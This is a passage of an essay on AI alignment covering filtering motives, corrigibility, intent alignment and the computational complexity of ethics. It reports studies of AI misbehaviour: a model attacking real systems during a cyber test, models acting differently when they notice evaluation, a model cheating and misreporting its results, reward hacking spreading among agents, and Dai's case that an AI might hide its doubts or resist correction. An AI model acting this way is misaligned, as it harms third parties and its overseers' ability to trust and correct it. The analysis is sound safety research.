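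His main argument is that an AI's motives can do different jobs, and some need much less precision than others. He compares sorting photographs into cats and other things with creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers' concept of a cat isn't quite the same as ours, and carefully altered pictures can fool them, but they still sort new photographs well. Creating the most cat-like image is more likely to expose any small difference between the machine's concept and ours, because the machine searches for whatever scores highest.

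An AI that tries to fill the future with good outcomes is like the machine that creates the image, so a slightly wrong idea of goodness could be disastrous. Carlsmith wants builders to aim for something closer to sorting. For example, an AI that refuses to do anything dishonest uses honesty as a filter. It looks for a good plan among those that pass, rather than for the most honest plan.

Suppose the AI has a concept that is similar to honesty but not quite the same, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts give the same answer in every case in the AI's training but differ in a few strange cases. If the AI never meets those cases, or if they are harmless, it will be as safe as an honest AI. People already manage with slightly different concepts. Two honest friends may disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying without either being a danger to the other.

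Carlsmith also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to conclude that an AI that wants something will act on it. An AI might see some benefit in taking over the world and still decide against it, because it objects to the methods required or because it might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would be so easy for the AI that even a slight wish to do so would be enough. That may be true of an AI far more powerful than humanity, but Carlsmith is mostly interested in earlier ones, which could help people make later ones safe.

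Photographs are an imperfect comparison because usually nobody is trying to fool the classifier, while an AI that searches hard for a profitable plan may in effect be trying to fool its own filter. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 100,000 are dishonest, and its filter catches 99.9% of the dishonest ones, leaving 100. If cheating is more profitable than honest work, the most profitable plan that passes the filter will probably be one of those 100.

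Carlsmith regards this problem, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour, as one of the two biggest difficulties for his approach. The other is how strongly the AI should hold to its constraints. If they are too weak, a large enough reward will outweigh them, and if they are too strong, the AI will be too cautious to be useful. He points out that both problems would remain even if the AI's concept of honesty were exactly ours. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, since it means the strangeness of an AI's motives isn't the main difficulty. But it is not very comforting, and Carlsmith himself thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to restrain an AI more intelligent than we are.

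He also complains that pessimists treat each case of an AI behaving badly as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. He thinks both should count. How much the good cases should count depends on why the AI behaved well.

### Saying and doing

Asking an AI about its intentions isn't enough to establish whether they are good, because language models sometimes defend a choice with principles that don't fit it. In 2026, a serious incident revealed a similar gap between what a model said about harm and what it did.

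The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left its internet access on, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to plant malicious code in other people's software.

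Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation at AISI. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

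This looks like the doctor who recognises the heart attack and goes back to dinner. But the model may have been more like someone too absorbed in a task to think about the consequences, in which case it had the knowledge and failed to use it. Either way, its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

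Later models behaved better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Only better training would make a model safer outside tests.

### Models that notice the test

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, suggest that models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examined transcripts of a model's behaviour using tools that read its internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected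 a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic published almost nothing about how the model's choices changed. If the model behaved better because it thought it was in a test, the results make it look safer than it is. If it sometimes behaved worse because it thought nothing was real, the results could make it look more dangerous than it is.

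A model can also suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. But the more often a model suspects a test, the fewer examples testers have of how it behaves when it doesn't, which are the examples they need. Watching models in ordinary use could supply more of them, but UK AISI's tests of models before release suggest that this is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

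Testers can also tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

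The experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings tentative. The model might also have learned something from the extra line about what people wanted. Still, a model that was avoiding shortcuts because it cared about doing the task properly shouldn't have needed the reminder.

Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models across a wider set of tasks, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. When peralice first read the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

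### Cheating that spreads

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents (copies of a model that can act on their own). The agents could cheat to pass the automatic check on their tasks, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

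Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The habit carried over to new problems. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

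Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Seeing the cheat may simply have shown them how to do it. They may also have taken the accepted cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed, but that wouldn't explain why they copied rejected ones.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but here a few lines in a shared record were enough to change the model's behavior. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would have concluded that they were fairly honest, and would have had no warning of how they would behave as a team.

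Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports some limits to these findings. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat deliberately, and warnings from agents that followed the rules slowed its spread. The effect of a bad example also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty check in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

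## Whether wanting to help can stand in for a moral code

Even if builders learn to give a machine lasting intentions, they still have to decide what it should intend. If it intends to do good, it has to work out what is good. Builders might not need to encode a whole morality if the machine instead intends to do what its operator wants, because it can then leave much of that question to the operator.

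Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, recommended the narrower aim of building an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, which he later called intent alignment. Working out what is right is a separate task, which an aligned AI would also attempt but might fail at, as people do.

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or notice one without realising that his employer would mind it. He might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make him less aligned in Christiano's sense, because the word describes his motives. For the same reason, learning more about his employer would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

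Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. Christiano counts him as aligned because he is trying to get her whatever she wants and apples are only his guess, even though in one sense he is trying to do something she doesn't want. Christiano doesn't excuse an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, because it would be hiding the plot knowing that people didn't want it to succeed.

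One reason to deal with motives first is that a well-meaning machine helps people correct its other faults, just as the kind neighbour would have welcomed advice about the chest pains. Christiano also thinks many of the other problems are much less urgent and will need quite different methods.

Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what counts as trying in a machine, and we can't tell what it is trying to do from what its training rewarded, since people don't aim for what evolution rewarded either. He finds "what the operator wants" even harder to define. The photograph study suggests that operators may not know their own preferences well.

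### What a willing assistant has to understand

Suppose Rosa asks an AI assistant to clear out her late father's flat by Friday. The assistant can hire a removal firm and tell the workers what to do with each object.

It starts with a rough idea of what she wants. The landlord needs the flat empty, and Rosa will want to keep some of the contents. She doesn't say any of this, so the assistant needs ordinary knowledge about leases and bereavement. Without it, the assistant might send the family photographs to the tip or have the workers remove the boiler. Language models usually manage this step because they learned this kind of knowledge in pretraining.

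Then the workers find a chipped mug by the sink. It looks like rubbish, but Rosa's father may have drunk from it every morning. The assistant can recognize that the mug might matter only if it knows that people become attached to things that belonged to the dead. Otherwise it will throw the mug away without realizing there was a decision to make.

A rule against doing anything irreversible wouldn't necessarily save the mug. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that whether an action is reversible depends on what we value. If Rosa only wanted something to drink from, buying a new mug for £3 would completely undo the loss.

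Once the assistant has noticed the doubt, it has to decide whether to ask. Christiano thinks it should consider how much the decision matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. If Rosa is sure to know the answer, the assistant should ask when

$$(1 - p)L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that its guess is right, $L$ is the harm if the guess is wrong, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose it is 90% sure that the mug is rubbish, Rosa would pay £200 to avoid losing it, and an interruption costs her £5. The expected harm of not asking is £20, so the assistant should ask.

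If the assistant thought the mug was worth only its shop price, it would put the expected harm at 30p and not ask. It also wouldn't ask if it knew what the mug meant to Rosa but was 99% sure this one was rubbish, because the expected harm would then be £2. So a helpful assistant can fail to ask because it doesn't understand Rosa or because it is overconfident. Asking every time wouldn't work either. If the flat contains 600 objects, the questions would cause her £3,000 worth of trouble, and she might as well clear it herself.

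On Wednesday Rosa phones and tells the assistant to stop. At a minimum, it has to recognise her and understand the word "stop", which takes much less intelligence than the earlier steps. It needs more intelligence to work out why she said it. She may want everything to stop, or only the sale of the books, because her brother has asked for them. If the assistant can't tell which she means, it should stop everything and ask her.

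Rosa also has to know that something has gone wrong. If nobody tells her that the workers found a mug, she can't do anything about losing it. An assistant that accepts every correction can still do a lot of damage if it doesn't understand which of its decisions she would want to hear about.

### How much intelligence the intention requires

Christiano had earlier said that a corrigible AI, one willing to accept correction, would among other things help its operator make better decisions, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. Dai objected that this seems to require at least near-human ability to model the operator and detect ambiguity. If so, an AI would need to be about as intelligent as a person before builders could rely on its intention to help.

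Christiano answered that he had meant an AI that helps to the best of its abilities, rather than one that reaches a required level of helpfulness. On this view, a weak machine can have the right intention and carry it out badly. There is still a lower limit on ability, because it may make no sense to ask whether a machine is aligned with someone it can't recognise or communicate with.

The intention to help needs little more than some way of representing the operator and what the operator wants, but it doesn't make a weak machine useful or safe. Dai argued that an AI worse than a typical person at modeling its operator must either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. He was especially worried about an AI that lacked the inborn abilities people use to understand each other. Such an AI might need superhuman intelligence to compensate, and would be dangerous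 until it reached that level.

Christiano didn't think such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, because understanding the operator is only one of the things that matter. He also doubted that an AI with human-level abilities overall would be worse than people at modelling people. He expected its skill at this to depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and what the model used that capacity for.

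Evidence from language models has since supported him on this point. Even small models contain a lot of information about what matters to people, and larger ones usually interpret requests correctly. They can still misjudge their situation, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the cybersecurity test.

Another participant in the discussion with Christiano compared the problem to that of a founder hiring a chief executive. If the two see the business very differently, the executive may ruin it without noticing any decision the founder would have wanted to discuss. The participant concluded that an assistant has to share much of its operator's way of seeing the world before it can know what to check. Christiano replied that an AI that overlooks a morally important decision might destroy a great deal of value, but that this wouldn't make it incorrigible. His reply is correct by definition, and it means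 that a corrigible AI can still cause a catastrophe.

### When the machine is certain

Corrigibility is willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible. Christiano thinks a corrigible AI will also be intent-aligned, but that an intent-aligned AI may not be corrigible. If he gave an AI a definition of his long-term values and it pursued them effectively, it would probably take power away from him for a while so that it could grow faster and keep him safer. It would be acting for his sake, but he couldn't stop it.

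Builders might try to avoid this by making the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to listen when someone tells it to stop. But its uncertainty shrinks as it learns. In the formula for when to ask, the expected harm of a wrong guess falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so an assistant that is certain it knows what Rosa wants will never ask her. It will also expect to serve her better by carrying on than by obeying an order to stop. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Rosa loses little if the AI is right about her, but if its method of learning was faulty, it can become certain of something false, and she can no longer correct it.

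Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem and may cause it sooner, since a more intelligent machine can become certain faster. A safer machine would stop when told to, even if it was sure that stopping was a mistake. Its builders would have to make it want to accept correction regardless of what it thinks the operator would like.

Microsoft proposed something similar for its own models in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather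 than work around the rules to finish it.

Suppose Rosa's assistant has to put the furniture into storage by Friday, but the warehouse gate needs a code that only her brother knows, and he isn't answering his phone. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the assistant should miss the deadline and tell her why. It shouldn't guess the code or trick the warehouse staff, even if it is sure she would be pleased. It can follow this rule without knowing much about ethics or Rosa, but it has to recognise that guessing the code would be a way around the rules.

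The draft is evidence of what one developer wants, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it was published. A model could recite the rule and still break it when a task was nearly finished, as Mythos 5 acted against its own stated judgements about harm.

### Dai's conflict between alignment and philosophy

Christiano's plan leaves people to work out what is right, and they may want AI to help with that too. Dai (2025), in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, argues that training an AI to be aligned may make it worse at this kind of philosophy.

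Dai points out that philosophers haven't settled what values are. Some think there are objective moral truths, and others think that what people ought to do depends on what they would want after reflection. Every theory has serious problems, so any person or AI that understands the subject well should be uncertain. The AI should therefore keep an open mind about several theories that imply it shouldn't always do what humans want.

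- If there are objective moral truths, they may conflict with what people want, and the AI should presumably follow the moral truths.
- If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach by reflecting, the AI has real values of its own, and it can't be sure that they match anyone else's.

So an AI that reasons well about ethics can't be completely sure that it ought to serve people. Dai thinks a competent person in this position should gather generally useful resources, avoid doing anything terrible, and decide how to use the resources once moral philosophy is solved. A competent AI should apparently do the same on its own behalf, but an AI that collects resources for purposes it hasn't yet chosen is close to what alignment researchers most want to prevent.

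Training could stop the AI from drawing this conclusion, but Dai expects it to distort the AI's thinking. The AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that belief fits best with being sure it should obey. It might say it is uncertain about ethics but never doubt its own values. It might also realise that it shouldn't be so sure about serving people, and hide this from them. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, because the AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters and understood them less well than it did.

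The argument works only if an AI's philosophical beliefs can change what it tries to do. Dai thinks they can in current AIs, and that this will remain true for the foreseeable future. This is plausible for a machine that reasons in words before it acts, but the effect may be weak. A nurse can be unsure whether morality is objective and still look after patients because she cares about them. Likewise, an AI that simply wanted to help people might find it interesting to ask whether moral truths exist, but see no reason in the question to stop helping. This reply is least reassuring for an AI that has learned to help people because it believes helping is right, since it could argue itself out of that belief and stop helping.

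One commenter suggested that the conflict might arise only if a single agent has to do everything. Developers could build some systems that do philosophical research without acting on it, others that plan on behalf of people or institutions, and simple tools that follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure this would remove the conflict, but at least nobody would have to train one system both to question its purpose and to be loyal to it. People would still have to decide which of the research systems' conclusions to accept, and the less they understood the arguments, the more they would rely on the systems' judgement.

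### Is a kind machine safe if it is bad at philosophy?

Dai has described several ways an AI could damage people's values while sincerely trying to help them. It might give them so much power, or change their circumstances so fast, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them irresistible pleasures, like far more addictive video games. If they asked for help with a moral question, it might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. A person who accepted it would then sincerely want the wrong thing, and an aligned assistant would help them get it.

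Christiano has similar fears, though he doesn't class them as failures of alignment. In an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, which he said was only a minority of what humanity stands to lose. He was also scared that AI would change how people talk to each other and how they work out what they want. A society that ended up with bad values in this way would be content with them, and nobody outside it could point out the mistake and let it try again.

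The danger is greatest where a mistake is hard to notice and hard to undo. Christiano and Dai discussed an AI that runs detailed simulations of minds without realising that the minds can suffer. Christiano would call this a moral error by an aligned AI. The operator might never find out about the simulations, and wouldn't know to object if they too believed that simulated minds feel nothing.

People disagree about how likely an AI is to avoid such errors. One person thinks an aligned AI will probably be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views that it wants to act on, so people can use AI to help them with the philosophy later. Another thinks a superintelligent AI has only a 30% or 40% chance of being good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe, if developers solve intent alignment but make no special effort on philosophy. These are personal judgements with little evidence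 behind them. The first is more convincing if people can wait before making any permanent decisions. Competition between companies or countries would make waiting harder, even if every AI was trying to help.

### The operator's own intentions

An intent-aligned AI wants to help its operator, so it does good only if the operator wants good things, or at least nothing very bad. If a swindler asks it to find lonely pensioners and win their trust, an AI fully aligned with the swindler will try to do so, and will ask sensible questions when the instructions are unclear.

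The essay *Intent alignment without moral alignment* contrasts such an AI with a morally aligned one, which would refuse to help the swindler. It argues that no AI can be fully aligned in both ways, because one that puts morality first might refuse any operator. It adds that people's ultimate goals often conflict, so one person can get what they want only at another's expense. Giving everyone a loyal assistant wouldn't remove these conflicts and might worsen them by making each side more effective.

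Developers can make a model less dependent on its users by putting their own rules above the users' wishes. A chatbot whose developer has forbidden fraud may refuse to help a swindler. But the model then has to understand fraud well enough to recognise a disguised case, and the developer has encoded a piece of morality. Even with a rule that keeps humans in control, the model's behaviour also depends on whether the developer's intentions are good, and competition or power might change them.

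Even a decent operator can pass a moral blind spot on to an AI. A perfectly aligned assistant to a slave owner in Archimedes' time would have helped him run his household. If it had begun to doubt that slavery was acceptable, it might have asked him, and he would have told it to carry on.

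## How much computation acting on good values needs

A machine with good values still has to work out how to act on them, and finding the best plan can take more computation than any machine could ever perform. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, by the philosopher Stenseke (2023), examines how much computation different moral theories require. It uses computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

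### Turning a moral decision into a computation

A computer needs a problem with a definite input and output. The input might be a list of possible acts with a value for each, and the output the act with the highest value. Nobody can state "be moral" in this form, so Stenseke analyses specific problems that arise under each moral theory. He mostly requires exact answers, because a theory under which one must do the best act includes no standard for how far short of the best is acceptable.

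In his simplest case, the machine can look up how good the result of any act would be. If it has 30 possible acts and can do only one, it needs 30 look-ups. If it can do one or two of them, it needs 465, for 30 single acts and 435 pairs. If it can do any number of them, it needs more than a billion.

Suppose an AI is trying to help Walter, a lonely old man. It could arrange a daily visitor, move him to a flat near his daughter, or get him a dog. A visitor would walk the dog, which would make both more valuable. His daughter would drop in at the new flat anyway, so a visitor would add less there. The flat doesn't allow pets, so he couldn't have the dog if he moved.

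| Acts | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Visitor | 6 |
| Flat | 5 |
| Dog | 4 |
| Visitor and flat | 7 |
| Visitor and dog | 11 |
| Flat and dog | −1 |
| All three | 1 |

Each act is good on its own, but doing all three is almost useless. The AI finds the best plan, the visitor and the dog, by comparing all eight combinations. Every further act doubles the number of combinations, because the AI can either do it or leave it out. With $n$ acts there are $2^n$ combinations, and

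$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about a second to check every combination of 30 acts, 37 years for 60, and 39 billion years for 90. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more acts in the same time. Order can matter too, since it is better to find out whether Walter is allergic to dogs before getting him one. Ten acts have 1,024 combinations, but nearly ten million possible plans when order counts.

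If the values follow no pattern, the AI has to check every combination, because any one it skipped might be the best. A pattern may let it find the best combination without checking them all.

### Degrees of difficulty

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$. For 30 acts, $n^2$ is only 900. Stenseke places moral problems in several complexity classes.

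| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time | Choosing the best single act from a list |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time | Finding 20 acts of which no two clash |
| PSPACE | A computer needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but may take very long | Planning for a limited period when it can see only part of the situation |
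| EXPTIME | A computer can find the answer in exponential time | Reasoning about what everyone knows that everyone else knows |
| Undecidable | No program can always find the answer | Planning for an unlimited future when it can see only part of the situation |

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the unsolved P versus NP question. Stenseke assumes, as most experts do, that no such method exists.

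### Consequences, duties and virtues

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. In Walter's case, the AI already knew the value of every combination, but a real machine would have to predict it. It could use a network of causes and effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. The machine can calculate probabilities quickly if the network is a simple chain, but in a tangled network, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a good approximation.

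Choosing the right action takes more computation when the situation can change without the machine observing it. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. The babysitters know what a child is doing only while they watch that child, and the others may be getting into mischief. Deciding whom to watch and when, in order to minimize mischief, is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

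A consequentialist can reply that acts should be judged by whether their results are good, but that nobody has to calculate results to choose an act. Stenseke notes that Bentham and Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, took this view. The reply is good, but it doesn't give a machine a method for deciding what to do.

Deontology, which judges acts by rules or duties, seems to need little computation. If a machine has stored the right response to every situation, it can look that response up. Stenseke cites research by Lindner and colleagues, who found that the time needed to check a plan against a set of duties grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. They found that the equivalent check for utilitarianism was among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

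A machine acting on a moral rule also has to recognise when the rule applies. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting anyone, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in many ways. Some rules also require information about other people. Under a simple version of the Golden Rule, a machine treats others as it would like them to treat it. This takes little computation, but a judge who followed it would never send anyone to prison. A better version uses the preferences of everyone affected. With two possible acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, that comes to 80 billion checks. A computer doing a billion checks per second would finish in 80 seconds, but finding out what 8 billion people prefer would take far longer.

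Some philosophers want rules that would benefit everyone if everyone followed them. Finding an arrangement that nobody would gain by breaking can be easy. Traffic lights are an example, since a driver who ignores them risks a crash. But finding the arrangement with the greatest total benefit is usually NP-hard.

More computation doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Suppose two players know they will meet exactly 100 times, and each time they can cooperate or cheat. Cheating is the better choice in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since both will cheat then, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Stenseke cites a 1985 proof by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

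Virtue ethics emphasises good character, which people develop through practice, so Stenseke treats it as a learning problem. A machine that has learned well can act quickly, because it did most of the work during training. He gives a standard formula for the number of examples it needs:

$$N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of rules the machine might learn, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we will accept, and $\delta$ is the chance that the machine learns a rule with a higher error rate. If each possible rule is 1,000 bits long, there are $2^{1000}$ of them, but about 70,000 examples are enough for a 99% chance of an error rate below 1%.

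That is encouraging, but the formula assumes that one of the possible rules is correct and that new cases resemble the examples. It also leaves out the work of finding a rule that fits the examples, which can be NP-hard. No method learns well in every possible world, so builders have to make assumptions about which cases are alike, and in ethics those assumptions are partly moral judgements. Stenseke acknowledges that modern machine learning works much better than this theory suggests. Language models learn to judge much as people do, and larger ones generally come closer.

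### What changed in October 2026

Stenseke wrote that problems with no polynomial-time solution take exponential time or longer. That isn't quite right, because some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. The assumption that P and NP are different doesn't rule them out. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule them out for one central problem, 3-SAT, but it has been neither proved nor disproved.

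A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "Walter gets a visitor, or he gets a dog, or he doesn't move." Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must be true, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can be true together. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every method of solving it takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, where $c$ is a positive constant and $n$ is the number of yes-or-no choices.

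OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so for large enough problems the algorithm beats $2^{cn}$ whatever $c$ is. It is still nowhere near polynomial. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm that also counts the solutions.

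The result affects some moral problems more than others. Suppose an AI wants to do as many good acts as possible, and the only constraint is that certain pairs clash. This can be rewritten as a problem like 3-SAT with only a few times as many choices as there are acts, so the new algorithm applies. If instead the acts have different costs and the AI has to spend a budget exactly, it faces the Subset Sum problem. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with this problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many choices. The best known methods take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ acts. For 30 acts, that is about 33,000 steps, compared with about a billion to check every combination.

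Most of Stenseke's conclusions survive because they need only the weaker claim that no polynomial-time method exists.

| Finding | What it depends on | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best of $2^n$ combinations with no pattern takes $2^n$ look-ups | Counting | Unchanged |
| Predicting effects in a tangled network is intractable | P and NP being different | Still expected, but "intractable" need not mean exponential |
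| Planning with a partial view for a limited period is intractable | P and PSPACE being different | Still expected |
| Reasoning about common knowledge is intractable | A proof that P and EXPTIME differ | Unchanged |
| No program can always plan best for an unlimited future with a partial view | A proof | Unchanged |

The refutation makes no practical difference to a machine choosing what to do. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses (choices or conditions), far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

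The same month, OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. This result matters more for machines that settle for approximate answers. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) had listed the conjecture among several assumptions that Fortnow thought nobody was likely to disprove soon. Another was a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been disproved too.

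The conjecture limits how well a fast method can approximate the answers to certain problems. Suppose an AI has a list of acts, some pairs of which clash, and must remove all the clashes by dropping as few acts as possible. It could repeatedly pick a clashing pair and drop both acts. This never drops more than twice as many as necessary, since at least one act in each pair had to be dropped. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor noticeably better than two unless P equals NP. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore strengthened the case against good approximations, while slightly weakening the case against exact answers.

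### Which moral problems are tractable?

All these results are about the worst case. A problem counts as hard if some inputs are hard, even if the ones people meet in practice are easy. For example, Vassilevska Williams and Williams note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (2024) that programs for problems like 3-SAT are often very efficient in practice, though some practical problems still take them exponential time. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that P versus NP is still unsolved, but that we are running out of real-world problems that would need P to equal NP. He predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the existing programs.

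Stenseke argues in his Moral Tractability Thesis that computational limits constrain moral behaviour and moral thought. He suggests that an agent can handle moral problems in which only a small part of the input makes the required computation grow rapidly. For example, an AI might have 1,000 possible acts, of which only ten affect one another's value. It can compare the 1,024 combinations of those ten and judge the other 990 separately, which takes about 2,000 look-ups instead of the $2^{1000}$ needed to compare every combination of all 1,000 acts.

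He wants philosophers to use the thesis as a test. If a theory is supposed to guide action but requires calculations its followers can't do, philosophers should revise it. The thesis could also help us decide when to blame someone, because a person who couldn't have worked out the right act is different from one who didn't care.

The thesis is vague about what counts as tractable for people, because nobody knows what kind of computer the brain is, if it is one at all. Stenseke also admits that his analysis leaves out emotions, relationships and institutions, all of which help people behave well. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is convincing if perfection means finding the best act in every possible situation. But a machine could fall short of this and still behave much better than we do.

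### What a limited agent can do

Acting on good intentions takes a lot of computation under consequentialism, mainly because consequentialism requires the best result. An AI that aims only to do a lot of good, rather than the most good, could start with the most valuable single act, keep adding whichever act helps most, and stop when no remaining act helps. For Walter, it would choose the visitor, add the dog, and reject the flat. With 30 acts, this method takes at most 465 look-ups. It happens to find the best plan for Walter, but in other cases it could miss a much better one.

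Fixed rules take the least computation to follow, as long as someone has already found good ones. Stenseke compares two societies with the same cooperative habits. In one, people worked out over thousands of encounters that cooperation benefits them. In the other, their mothers told them to "always be kind". Both groups are equally well off, though only the first knows why the habits work. But people who follow a rule without knowing why it works may not notice when it stops working, or when a different rule would be better. And if an agent has to justify each rule to everyone it affects, following rules can take as much computation as calculating consequences.

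Learned good character also lets a limited agent act well in familiar situations. The good doctor who lives next door to the man with chest pains has trained for years, so she recognises a heart attack and calls an ambulance without comparing a billion plans.

Many designs for moral machines use rules to exclude terrible acts and calculation to choose among the rest. The machine must then decide how long to calculate. A self-driving ambulance that spent ten minutes finding the fastest route to a patient could arrive later than one that took the first reasonable route it found.
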